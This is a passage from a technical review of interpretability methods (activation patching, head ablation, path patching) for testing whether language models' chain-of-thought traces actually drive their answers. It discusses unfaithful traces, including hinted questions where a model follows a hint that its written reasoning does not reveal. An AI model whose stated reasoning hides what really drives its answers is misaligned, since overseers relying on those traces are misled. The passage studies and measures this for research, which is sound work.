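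In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) remove one step but, unlike Ye and colleagues, keep all the later ones. They then measure how much less likely each later step becomes. This has the opposite weakness, because the final answer to 204 + 443 may barely change while the later steps still contain 644 and 647. But their method scores the influence of every step on every later one, so it could still detect that 644 depended on 604 and 647 on 644. These scores are more useful for circuit mapping than a single score for the final answer, because each link gives a pair of positions that a head might connect.

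### Solutions in the hidden states of failed traces

Patching can also show which steps contain useful information that the model did not use. In Mehrafarin and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 211 traces on GSM8K that ended in a wrong answer. All but six of them contained at least one hidden state that produced the right answer when patched into the answer-only run.

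In one problem, bamboo grows 30 inches a day and is now 20 feet tall, and the model must find how many days the bamboo will take to reach 600 inches. The original trace left out the current height and answered 600 / 30 = 20 days. When given one hidden state from that trace, taken at the word "find" in layer 7, the answer-only run converted 20 feet to 240 inches, subtracted it from 600, and got 12 days.

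A patched run that gives the right answer may just have made a second attempt at the problem, so its success doesn't show that the original trace already encoded the answer. Llama solves about 85% of these problems when it writes out its reasoning, and a fresh attempt will sometimes succeed where the first one failed. In the median failed trace, 8.1% of the patches gave the right answer. New traces sampled for the same 211 problems would provide a baseline for that rate. If they succeed about as often, the hidden states may contribute little more than a prompt to reason again. The random-vector control doesn't provide this baseline because it used a random sample of problems, not specifically the failed ones.

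The follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extends the method to 25 tasks. For each question, it averages the states that led to the right answer, subtracts half the average of those that didn't, and rotates the final hidden state of the answer-only prompt to point in the resulting direction. For Llama, this gave the right answer on 64% of the questions the model had got wrong both with and without a trace.

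But the researchers use the right answer to sort the states when they build the direction, so on a multiple-choice question the direction could simply favour the correct option. Averaging the directions over a whole task gave 46% accuracy, the same as the plain answer-only prompt, and predicting the direction from the prompt did no better. However, a probe could tell the two kinds of state apart on new questions, with an average AUC of 0.84 for Llama, which is some evidence of a more general difference.

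These results seem to conflict with Ye and colleagues' results about which part of a trace is important. In the same model on the same dataset, 33.6% of patches from the first quarter of the trace succeeded, compared with 22.0% from the last quarter, while NLDD peaked at step 6 of 8. Both can be right if the early states carry an approach to the problem and the late steps contain the numbers the model uses to produce the answer. The late steps are the better place to look for the heads that supply the answer.

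### Comparing the answer with its explanation

The coarse search can cover the prompt as well as the trace. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) use it to compare what a model's answer and its explanation depend on. They change a few words of the prompt, then denoise one token and one layer at a time to produce a grid of effects on the answer. They make a second grid for the explanation, averaging over its tokens, and use the cosine similarity of the two grids as their faithfulness score. A score of 1 means the answer and the explanation depend on the same tokens and layers in the same proportions.

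The experiments covered six Gemma 2 models, using 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. The chat version scored higher than the base version in all nine comparisons, for example 0.39 against 0.18 for the 9B model on commonsense questions. Training may not be the only reason for the difference, because the base models had three worked examples in their prompts and the chat models had none. Patching ten neighbouring layers at once gave nearly the same scores as patching single layers, which is encouraging for coarse searches. In 17 of the 18 cases, the two grids agreed more on which tokens mattered than on which layers did.

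The models wrote these explanations after giving their answers, so the explanations couldn't have influenced the answers. Even a perfect score would show only that the explanation and the answer draw on the same parts of the prompt. A reasoning trace could also draw on the same parts as the answer without affecting it. For example, if the model adds 204 and 443 directly and also writes correct steps, the answer and the steps both depend on those two numbers. Yeo and colleagues' score is therefore evidence about whether an explanation is accurate, while the CoT Mediation Index and NLDD are meant to measure whether the answer depends on the trace.

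### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Picking out the important steps by reading the trace would save researchers a great deal of computation. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this. They cut each trace at every step, sampled 50 continuations from each cut, and measured the share that reached the original answer. A step's importance is the change in that share when the step is added. In one geometry trace, the model began two steps with "Alternatively" and looked for a mistake in each. One step left the share unchanged. In the other, the model found a sign error, and the share rose from about 52% to 94%.

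Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it very probably changes the share by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps qualified in traces from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off. The best model prompted to judge importance scored nine times lower than the limit set by measurement noise, on a scale that rewards finding the rare important steps without false alarms. Fine-tuned models scored 0.28–0.30 on traces that ended in a wrong answer (limit about 0.6), but only 0.065–0.10 on traces that ended in the right answer (limit 0.51–0.64). Some of their success on wrong answers may come from an easy clue, since the consequential step is often the one that states the answer.

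So a researcher shouldn't choose steps for patching by how important they sound. But low importance in this sense doesn't mean the model ignores the step. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. The step that works out one part of it may be necessary, but it scores zero because the model would have written something equivalent anyway. Likewise, every step of 204 + 443 could score zero even if the model copies its answer from the last step.

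This explains an apparent conflict over GSM8K. Du and colleagues found that traces on easy sets such as GSM8K were less likely to contain a consequential step than traces on competition problems, while Ye and colleagues report NLDD scores of 61 to 97 on GSM8K. The two studies used different models, but their measures would differ even on the same model. Resampling measures whether a step made the outcome less uncertain, while corruption tests whether a wrong step would change the outcome. If the model does a calculation reliably and then reads the result back from its trace, that step scores low on resampling and high on corruption.

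Hints produce a similar ambiguity. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking mode on, 100 moral dilemmas from an online forum. Without a hint, 58% of its traces had at least one consequential step. With a hint suggesting an answer, only 15% did, and the model's answer matched the hint 95% of the time. The hint made the outcome nearly certain from the start, but it could have affected the answer directly or through a trace that predictably supported the hinted answer. Patching the trace positions would help distinguish these two routes.

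No single measure seems safe to use alone. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, compared several faithfulness tests on four tasks and found that their performance varied with the task and the model. Graded scores generally did better than yes-or-no tests but could be sensitive to noise. Simply replacing the trace with filler tokens did best overall, so it is a sensible check on any layer or step that the coarse search picks out. If patching the trace has a large effect but replacing the whole trace with filler leaves the answer unchanged, the patch may have disrupted the model's computation, or the model may reach the same answer by the direct route when the trace is missing.

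## Finding the attention heads that read the trace and those that bypass it

Patching the residual stream layer by layer shows roughly where information leaves the trace and where it arrives at the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, did this with three small models distilled from DeepSeek R1. They paired the question "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?", for example, with the same question about a hexagon. They padded the two traces so that the closing phrases lined up, then replaced the vector at the token that gave the trace's conclusion with the matching vector from the other run. In their main example, this moved the logit difference up to about halfway towards its value in the other run. The effect faded in the middle layers, where patching began to work at the last position before the answer.

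Heads in these middle layers are the obvious candidates because only attention heads move information between positions. If the handover spans nine of the 32 layers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the researcher needs to patch 288 heads at the answer position instead of 1,024.

Zhang and colleagues describe their patch as highly effective at flipping the answer, but if the two runs favour their answers equally strongly, a patch that moves the model halfway from one to the other only produces a tie. The patched token also contained the finished conclusion. The effect was stronger when the closing phrase used the same "boxed" marker as the answer, which suggests that the model copied the conclusion, so the result is weak evidence about the earlier steps.

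### What makes a head a reader or a bypass

An attention head adds a vector at the answer position, and that vector is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to:

$$o = \sum_j a_j W_{OV} x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $a_j$ is the share of attention that position gets, and $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that determines what the head copies. A head may attend mostly to the trace and still copy information about the prompt, because the vector at a trace position can hold information about both.

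Classifying heads by what changes their effect on the answer is safer. For the sum 204 + 443, a researcher could use two pairs of runs. In the first pair, the question stays the same but the last step of the trace gives either 647 or 657. In the second, the trace stays the same but the question is either 204 + 443 or 204 + 453. The researcher swaps one head's output at the answer position between the two runs of a pair and checks whether the model's preference between 647 and 657 shifts.

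| What the head does | Swap when only the trace differs | Swap when only the question differs |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the total from the last step | Preference shifts | No effect |
| Carries information straight from the question | No effect | Preference shifts |
| Attends to the trace but copies information about the question stored there | Little or no effect | Preference shifts |
| Combines the question and the trace | Preference shifts | Preference shifts |
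| Signals that a number is due | No effect | No effect |

A head that reads the trace should pass the trace-swap test, and blocking its attention to the trace should remove the effect. A head that bypasses the trace should pass the question-swap test, and the effect should remain when the vectors at the trace positions stay fixed. Without this condition, a head that picks up the question from the trace positions would look the same as one that attends to the question directly. For a hinted question, the swap changes the professor's choice instead of a number.

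A head that only formats the answer fails both swaps because it does the same thing for 647 and 657. Removing it would lower both scores or make the model write a word where a number should be. An unrelated head also fails both swaps, but removing it changes nothing.

These tests apply when the model produces its answer. A head that reads a hint while the model is still writing the trace may be part of the mediated route, since it can affect which fact or argument comes next. Macar and colleagues point out that a hint could alter the reasoning early, when the model frames the question, or late, when it weighs the evidence. The same head might also read the hint when the model answers, so researchers should test it separately at the trace positions and at the answer.

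Heads that read the trace and heads that bypass it may also work at the same time. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) made what they believed was the first attempt to study chain-of-thought reasoning mechanistically. They reported several parallel routes to the answer in Llama-2 7B as it solved multi-step puzzles about fictional categories. Heads that moved information along the relationships between categories appeared in the first half of the network, and heads that wrote the answer token appeared in the second half, with a "functional rift" in the middle layers.

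Later papers describe this rift differently. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, one route in the model works on the problem directly while another follows the steps, and the two converge in later layers. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) describes the rift as a shift from using what the model learned in pretraining to reasoning from the context. The rift would be evidence of a bypass only under the survey's description. Even then, if both routes lead to the same answer, a head that raises that answer's score could belong to either route. The addition pairs therefore use a question and a trace that lead to different answers.

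### Heads that attend strongly to the trace

Attention weights are easy to record, which makes them a tempting shortcut for finding the heads that read the trace. Zhang and colleagues ran their three models on 100 maths problems from MATH-500 and measured how much attention each head gave to the trace while the model wrote its answer. They call the top heads "reasoning-focus heads". The top ten in each model were mostly in the middle layers (8–16 in R1-Llama-8B, 14–22 in R1-Qwen-7B and 12–20 in R1-Qwen-1.5B). They overlapped little with the top induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, or the top retrieval heads.

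Some heads in early layers also scored highly, but only because traces are long. They spread their attention almost evenly over earlier tokens such as punctuation and prepositions. If a prompt has 60 tokens and the trace has 940, a head that attends evenly to all of them puts 94% of its attention on the trace without selecting anything. Attention weights must also add up to 1, so a head attends somewhere even when there is nothing useful to copy.

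The middle-layer heads look more selective. In the examples the researchers plotted, attention moved through the trace in order as the model wrote its answer, often stopping near "wait" or "alternatively", where the model had begun to check its work. But the "answer" here is everything after the trace, and these models typically write out the solution again before giving the result. A head that follows the trace during that write-up may be helping to copy the working, while the final number comes from elsewhere. For studying unfaithful traces, it would be better to measure attention only where the model is about to give its final answer.

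One of their cases shows how useful such a head might be. R1-Qwen-1.5B had to simplify an expression to the form Ar² + Br + C. It wrote that "C is 0" without giving a reason, and lost the constant −24. Attention averaged over all heads went mostly to nearby words, but one reasoning-focus head in layer 16 gave about five times the average weight to an earlier remark that 0r³ is 0 and can be ignored. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model confused the two terms. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by rewording the remark or blocking that head's attention to it.

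They acknowledge that strong attention doesn't guarantee dependence, so they also ran the patching experiment. But they patched the residual stream rather than individual heads, so although the reasoning-focus heads are in roughly the layers where the information moves, other heads in those layers could be moving it.

### Patching heads from a run with a trace

Dura and colleagues patched individual heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 336, on 32 short arithmetic word problems from the SVAMP dataset. They inserted head outputs from the trace into an answer-only run, as described earlier, and judged the result by two measures.

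Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the model's whole output distribution $P$ with the distribution $Q$ from the run with a trace:

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693. The Margin Recovery Ratio (MRR) applies the recovery formula given earlier to the right answer's margin, which is the right answer's logit minus the highest logit of any other token.

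The measures can select very different heads. In one subtraction problem, patching the heads chosen by JSD cut the right answer's probability from 23.9% to 2.5%, while patching those chosen by MRR raised it to 56.4%. JSD also rewards similarity to the run with a trace even when that run's answer is wrong, as it was for 11 of the 32 problems.

No single head produced a meaningful shift. The researchers then grouped the trace's tokens by part of speech, averaged each head's effect within each group, and took the three best heads from every group. After removing duplicates, they patched the remaining heads together, about 12 per problem.

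| Source of the patched activations | Average JSD (lower is closer) | Average MRR |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.3865 | 0 |
| Trace for the same problem | 0.2415 | 0.1780 |
| Trace for a different problem | 0.2594 | 0.0962 |
| Random activations | 0.4018 | −0.0032 |

The joint patches worked, and random activations did not. Dura and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a distributed set of heads supports reasoning. But activations from a different problem lowered JSD 88% as much as those from the right one, so most of this shift probably reflects something general, such as the form of the answer. MRR gives better evidence that the patched activations carry information about the particular problem, since those from a different problem had only 54% of the effect. Even the best patch, though, recovered less than a fifth of the margin.

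The scores are probably also too high, because the researchers chose heads separately for each problem using the same measure they reported. They chose heads for the different-problem patches in the same way, so those heads also fitted the target problem. The random control had fewer chances to find a good fit, because the researchers tried only one random vector for each head but tried its real outputs from every part-of-speech group. It would be fairer to choose the heads on one set of problems and test them on another, as Nguyen and colleagues do.

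These results don't show which heads read the trace either. The patched outputs came from positions within the trace, so they contained whatever the head had copied there, possibly straight from the question. The next step would be to apply the trace and question swaps at the answer position, perhaps starting with head 10 in layer 14, which JSD selected for 21 of the 32 problems.

### What removing those heads did

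Dura and colleagues then set the selected heads to zero and measured accuracy with a trace, without a trace, and on bare equations such as "28.0 − 15.0 =". The table gives the results for heads chosen by JSD.

| Heads set to zero | With a trace | Without a trace | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 31.3% | 34.4% |
| Chosen with the same problem's trace | 0.0% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Chosen with a different problem's trace | 9.4% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
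| Chosen with random activations | 12.5% | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| Chosen at random | 37.5% | 15.6% | 34.4% |

Removing heads chosen for their response to random activations did almost as much damage as removing those chosen with real activations. The result fell from 65.6% to 12.5% rather than to zero, a difference of four problems. The gap was larger for heads chosen by MRR, at 6.3% with real activations against 28.1% with random ones. The JSD sets chosen with real and random activations shared only about two heads per problem, so removing quite different sets of heads can do almost equal damage. Dura and colleagues acknowledge that the random-activation method may favour heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. The real-activation method may partly do so as well.

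Removing the selected heads also hurt the model on bare equations, where there is no trace to read. It continued "28.0 − 15.0 =" with 28.0. So at least some of these heads help with arithmetic or with producing numbers generally.

In the condition with a trace, the model wrote every token without these heads. In one problem, it repeated "2 feet * 12 feet = 24 feet" and never reached an answer. In another, it mixed the worked example's six friends into a question about planks. The heads are evidently important for writing a coherent trace, but they may not transfer its result to the answer. To test whether they do, a researcher could let the intact model write the trace and remove the heads only for the answer token. If the model still gives the same answer, the heads were needed to write the trace but not to read the result from it.

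### Why a negative score doesn't identify a bypass

Some patches make the right answer less likely, but this does not show that the heads involved work against the trace or bypass it. If a head takes its information only from the question, its output should be nearly the same in two runs with the same question and different traces. Swapping that output between the runs should have almost no effect, so a bypass head should score near zero in this test. Unrelated heads also score near zero, so only the question swap can identify a bypass head.

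Negative scores have other explanations. A head may normally suppress the leading answer, as some heads in GPT-2 small do with the correct name. It may read the trace correctly when the trace is wrong. Or its output may disrupt the model in a position where it would not normally occur.

MRR can even be negative when the patch helps. Suppose the margin is 2 without a trace and 1 with one, because the trace misleads the model. If a patch raises the margin to 2.5, then

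$$\text{MRR} = \frac{2.5 - 2}{1 - 2} = -0.5$$

In one addition problem that the model got wrong with a trace, Dura and colleagues' joint patch raised the target answer's probability from 28.2% to 52.3%, yet MRR was −0.03. The trace itself may have reduced the margin, or the patch may have raised the closest competitor as well. Reporting the three margins would show which happened.

### Receiver heads and the writing of long traces

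Bogdan and colleagues looked for heads that repeatedly attend to the same few sentences of a trace. They used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 and 20 traces, one right and one wrong for each of ten hard maths problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For each head, the researchers calculated how much attention each sentence received from later sentences, excluding nearby ones. They ranked the heads by kurtosis, which is high when a few sentences receive far more attention than the rest, and called the top heads "receiver heads".

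Heads ranked broadly similarly on both halves of the problems (correlation 0.67). The 16 highest-ranked heads also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, but random heads reached 0.45. The favoured sentences were mostly about planning, backtracking or checking, rather than calculations. A sentence's position in the trace also affects these scores, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge. Later sentences compete with more sentences for attention, but they are also closer on average to the sentences that attend to them.

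To see whether receiver heads matter, the researchers removed them while the model solved 32 problems, 16 times each. As a control, they removed the same number of other heads from the same layers. This is a better control than choosing heads from the whole network, because receiver heads are more common in late layers.

| Heads removed (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
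|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. The researchers reported a significant gap between the two kinds only after removing 512 heads, over a quarter of the model's total. Receiver heads do seem somewhat more important than others, but this result falls far short of identifying a small circuit. As in Dura and colleagues' ablations, the heads were missing throughout the reasoning, so the loss could come entirely from worse traces.

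Bogdan and colleagues also tested for causation by suppressing attention. They blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first proposed 20, decided to check, calculated 19, and then attributed the discrepancy to the leading zero. Blocking attention to the sentence where it decided to check strongly changed its predictions in both the sentence that noted the answer 19 and the one that proposed the explanation.

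The resulting scores correlated modestly with those from resampling the text, averaging 0.20 over all sentence pairs and 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. Some disagreement is expected, because resampling also captures effects that pass through the sentences in between. Suppression puts the model in an unusual situation, though, since it normally has access to every earlier sentence.

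The method blocks all heads at once, so it shows which sentences are linked but not which heads link them. A researcher could block one head's attention from the answer position to the trace, but that can change what the head does. Suppose the head gives 80% of its attention to the trace, 10% to the question and 10% to other text. If the researcher applies the mask before normalising the weights, the question's share rises to 50%. A head that normally reads the trace might then start supplying information from the question.

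None of these head studies selected traces for being unfaithful. Dura and colleagues used ordinary traces for word problems, Zhang and colleagues used maths problems and simple comparisons, and Dutta and colleagues used step-by-step solutions to puzzles. Bogdan and colleagues included traces with wrong answers, but a wrong answer can follow faithfully from a mistaken step. Macar and colleagues did study traces that omit an influential hint, but they resampled text and didn't look for heads. The heads found so far are therefore candidates for reading a trace that the model uses. It isn't known whether they become inactive, or whether other heads override them, when a trace is unfaithful. This could be tested directly by running the trace and prompt swaps on hinted questions, with separate results for traces that carry the hint's effect and traces that don't.

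## Path patching: separating the direct route from the route through the trace

Suppose the head swaps identify two heads that matter for a hinted question: head 8.3 (layer 8, head 3) at a position in the trace, and head 20.5 at the answer position. Swapping the output of either one makes the model less likely to follow the professor. Head 8.3 might copy the professor's choice into the trace position, where head 20.5 reads it. Alternatively, head 20.5 might read the choice straight from the prompt, while a third head reads what head 8.3 wrote. The head swaps would give the same list of important heads in both cases. Dura and colleagues' joint patches have the same limitation, since they show that a dozen or so heads work together but not which heads read the output of which others.

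Path patching tests the connection between two components by changing what one receives from the other while keeping everything else the same. Wang and colleagues introduced it in their work on the names task.

### Testing one connection

The test needs a sender, a receiver and two matched prompts. (A receiver here is any component at the end of the connection, not one of Bogdan and colleagues' "receiver heads".) In the hinted example, the professor endorses B in the first prompt and C in the second.

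1. Run the model on both prompts and save all the activations.
2. Run the first prompt again with the sender's output taken from the second run. Hold every other head at its saved output from the first run.
3. Record the input that the receiver would get under these conditions.
4. Run the first prompt once more with the receiver's input set to the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver respond normally.
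5. Measure how far the logit difference between B and C has moved.

Holding the other heads fixed stops the change from reaching the receiver through a third head. Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers recompute, so a "direct" connection in their sense can still pass through an MLP layer.

An attention head has three inputs, and the researcher can patch each one separately. The match between the query and the keys determines where the head attends, and the values supply what it copies. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output of GPT-2 small. They first found three heads that wrote the right name, then four earlier heads that steered the attention of those three by acting on their queries. In a hinted question, the hint could act on the values of a late head, which would then copy the professor's letter. It could also act on the query and direct the head to whichever sentence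 of the trace supports that letter, in which case the head would copy content from the trace that the prompt had selected.

A researcher working backwards through a trace has to stop at the written words. To follow a copied "647" further back, they have to repeat the analysis on the earlier run that wrote it, with the score for "647" as the output.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single connections to any set of paths. For a network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the running total, the output is

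$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Normally $x_0$ to $x_3$ are all the same input. Giving each path its own copy lets the researcher change $x_3$ alone, which tests the path through both layers without disturbing the others. To test a whole circuit diagram, the researcher replaces the input to every path the diagram leaves out and measures how much the output changes.

Their results show that a circuit diagram can look complete and still omit important paths. They tested the textbook account of induction, in which a model that has seen "Nathan" completes a later "N" with "athan", on a small model with 16 attention heads. They scored the paths on a scale where 0% means doing no better than feeding the induction heads random text, and 100% means matching the full model's loss on every token. The textbook paths scored 28.2%. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend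 to their own position raised the score to 48.6%.

### Blocking each route in turn

The same idea can separate the direct route from the route through the trace. Each token position receives information from earlier positions only through their keys and values. The researcher can therefore force the same trace after both prompts, then compute the answer using the keys and values of the prompt from one run and those of the trace from the other. The numbers here are invented.

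| Keys and values at prompt positions | Keys and values at trace positions | Score for B minus score for C |
|---|---|---|
| Professor says B | Professor says B | 3.0 |
| Professor says C | Professor says B | 2.2 |
| Professor says B | Professor says C | 1.8 |
| Professor says C | Professor says C | −1.0 |

Blocking the direct route from the endorsement of B (second row) lowers the model's preference for B by 0.8. Blocking the route through the trace positions (third row) lowers it by 1.2. Blocking both lowers it by 4.0, twice the sum of the separate effects, because either route alone is nearly enough to make the model choose B.

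As in the mediation example, the effect of one route depends on whether the other is blocked. Blocking the direct route lowers the score by 0.8 (20% of the total effect) when the trace route is open, but by 2.8 (70%) when the trace route is already blocked. In a model that follows the hint only when both routes agree, the separate effects would add up to more than the total. For example, if the middle rows were 0.0 and −0.4, the separate effects would be 3.0 and 3.4. It is therefore safest to report all four scores.

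A simpler test prevents the answer position from attending to the prompt, but information can still bypass the trace. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes this in models that answer questions about images, where tokens between the question and the answer had already copied the question's content. The answer position could still read it from those tokens, and cutting its attention to the question lowered accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532. With a reasoning trace, the words "The answer is" could pass on the hint in the same way. Recomputing the activations at those words with the mixed keys and values assigns their contribution to the route that supplied the information.

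*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a convincing test of this kind on Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. The input was a row of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and the model had to name the letter inside the star. At the word "star", the model computed which panel to use, and 16 "relay heads" then carried that location to the position where the answer was due. The researchers changed the location stored at "star" and passed the change only to the relay heads. The answer changed to match the new location in 89.0% of cases. When they kept the change but gave the relay heads their original values, the original answer returned in 99.8% of cases.

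Their data also show that the effects of patching single tokens need not add up to the effect of patching them all together. Giving the relay heads values from the other run for all earlier tokens changed the answer in 87.5% of cases. Doing so for the shape word alone changed it in 47.3%, for the question mark alone in 9.9%, and for any other single token in at most 0.2%. Some of the shortfall may arise because this measure counts only changed answers, so it misses shifts too small to change the answer.

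### Mapping the decisions inside a trace

Nguyen and colleagues mapped connections in traces that models do follow. In a typical step of their templated logic puzzles, the model selects the premise M from the list of known facts, applies Rule 4 (if M then T) and adds T to the list. The researchers fed correct traces to four models and looked for tokens that were hard for the models to predict. Most of these belonged to three decisions: which premise to select, whether to stop selecting premises, and which rule to apply.

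They then made matched puzzles for each decision.

| Decision | What differs between the two puzzles |
|---|---|
| Which premise to select | A fact, changed both in the puzzle and in the trace's list of known facts |
| Whether to stop | The rules' conditions, so that the next rule needs two premises instead of one |
| Which rule to apply | The contents of the rules, or the premise that the trace has just selected |

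Their sufficiency score applies the recovery formula given earlier to denoising, and their necessity score applies it to noising, so a low necessity score means the model needs the heads. They ranked heads one at a time by sufficiency, then tested the highest-scoring ones together on new puzzles.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching the top 30 of 1,024 heads (about 3%) closed nearly the whole gap for selecting premises and rules. Patching the same proportion of heads gave similar results in the other four models. For the decision to stop, patching closed roughly 60–85% of the gap. Corrupting these heads in the clean run removed most of the normal behaviour. The results held for three trace templates, though all three had the same step structure.

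The 3% applies to each decision separately, so a full step involves more heads than that. The researchers also patched these heads at the last position before the decision. As with other late patches, high sufficiency may therefore locate only the end of the circuit.

The heads that read the facts and rules were in earlier layers and restored much less. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that many heads read the same information, so a few cannot restore the behaviour alone and others make up for their loss. The heads that read the premise just selected were an exception and had a stronger effect. The pairs aren't comparable, though, because the selected premise changes at one place in the trace, whereas a changed fact appears in both the puzzle and the trace. The stronger effect therefore may not mean that models read their own traces through fewer heads than they use for the prompt. Changing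 the fact in only one place would show which copy the model uses.

Nguyen and colleagues also drew a graph of the strongest connections among the top five heads for each role. In Llama, for instance, head 10.2 passes information about rule conditions to head 14.23, and head 17.24 helps select both premises and rules. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they did not hold the other components fixed, so an arrow from a head that reads the puzzle to one that makes a decision could include a detour through trace positions. They acknowledge this and describe the arrows as causal dependencies rather than direct information paths. They also note that a connection's score can't exceed the receiving head's own influence on the output, so the graph favours connections to heads with a large influence.

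Nguyen and colleagues make a less convincing claim about order. Heads that match rule conditions and select rules tend to be in earlier layers than heads that determine when to stop selecting premises, although the rule comes last in the trace. They take this to reflect an intrinsic structure of the models. But each decision happens at a different token, in a different run of the network, so the order of the layers doesn't show which decision came first.

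### Removing the heads

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether models need these heads by setting the top few for each role to zero at every token. This removed about 1% of all heads for one decision and 3% for all three. The table shows the percentage of correct reasoning steps on generated puzzles. With no heads removed, Llama got about 50% right and Qwen3-8B about 65%.

| Heads removed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | phi-4 |
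|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise selection | 25.4% | 42.3% | 15.5% | 36.3% |
| Stopping | 1.2% | 32.6% | 6.2% | 60.5% |
| Rule selection | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 8.4% |
| All three | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers did far less damage. The rule-selection heads mattered most in every model. They include the heads that read the premise just written, which fits the idea that the models rely on their own traces here. However, the heads were also removed while the models read the puzzle, so some of the damage may have come from that step.

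Removing all three sets also reduced accuracy on two established logic benchmarks, to 33–41% on ProofWriter, where chance is 33.3%, and to 0–35% on PrOntoQA, where chance is 50%. Llama scored zero on PrOntoQA because it repeated itself until it ran out of space. Llama and phi-4 followed the trace template in more than 94% of their outputs on these benchmarks, so their errors were not simply due to losing the format. In one case, phi-4 used a rule that numpuses are fruity to conclude that Rex is a numpus, then added this to its list of facts. The Qwen models followed the template in only 1.3–44.0% of their outputs.

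Removing the heads for one decision lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, little more than removing random heads did in Qwen3-8B and phi-4, but the gap was larger in Llama and Qwen3-4B. Removing all three sets of heads lowered MMLU scores further, though less than it lowered logic scores. The heads are clearly important for deduction but not specific to it.

These maps are a useful baseline for unfaithful traces because the written steps affect what comes next. Changing the selected premise in the trace changes which rule the model outputs. The maps cover only choices within the trace, so a study of unfaithful traces would need to add the connections into the last token, which gives the verdict of true or false.

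An earlier paper, *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024), suggests what a bypass might look like on such puzzles. It examined Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B as they computed the first token of a proof, with no written reasoning before it. It found four families of heads, which locate the relevant rule, move information about it, process the facts and make the decision. If heads like these determined the verdict at the end of a full trace, using only the puzzle's rules and facts, the written steps would have little effect on it. Mapping both circuits in one model is a sensible next experiment.

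### Approximating thousands of connections

Path patching needs separate runs for every connection, and even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). The same way of counting gives about 1.6 million for Llama 3.1 8B, if each head has its own query, key and value inputs. ACDC, an automatic method, tests and removes connections step by step. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) explains that this avoids testing connections exhaustively but still relies on repeated patching.

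Edge attribution patching is much cheaper. It applies the attribution patching formula given earlier to connections, with the gradient taken at the receiver's input. For a connection from $u$ to $v$, the estimated change in the loss $L$ is

$$\Delta L \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's outputs in the clean and corrupted runs. As with single components, three passes are enough to score them all.

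The estimate can again miss a large effect when the gradient is near zero. Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem with EAP-IG, a variant that averages the gradient over five points between the corrupted and clean inputs. On six tasks, they compared the circuits found by both versions with circuits built from actual patching. For subject–verb agreement, plain edge attribution patching gave circuits that reproduced none of the model's behaviour until they contained 1,000 connections, while EAP-IG avoided this problem. On the names task, both versions levelled off at a circuit faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from actual patching quickly passed 0.8.

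Results with edge attribution patching are mixed in other work too. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses EAP-IG to study heads that emerge in reasoning models during post-training. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies errors with balanced parentheses, reports that edge attribution patching didn't produce circuits with reasonable circuit faithfulness, and uses activation patching instead. Candidate connections from edge attribution patching therefore need to be checked with real patching, just as single components do.

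### Keeping track of positions

Standard edge attribution patching sums a connection's scores over all token positions, which makes it hard to separate the two routes. The result may show that head 8.3 feeds head 20.5, but not whether it does so through the prompt or the trace.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) describes two further errors that come from summing a connection's scores across positions. If a connection scores 2.0 at a trace position and −1.9 at a prompt position, the sum is only 0.1 and the connection disappears from the circuit. A connection that scores 0.02 at each of 200 positions totals 4.0, and would outrank one that scores 3.0 at the single position where the model copies its answer. For GPT-2 small on the names task, allowing scores to cancel changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% between different samples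 of the data. Adding up many small scores changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between samples.

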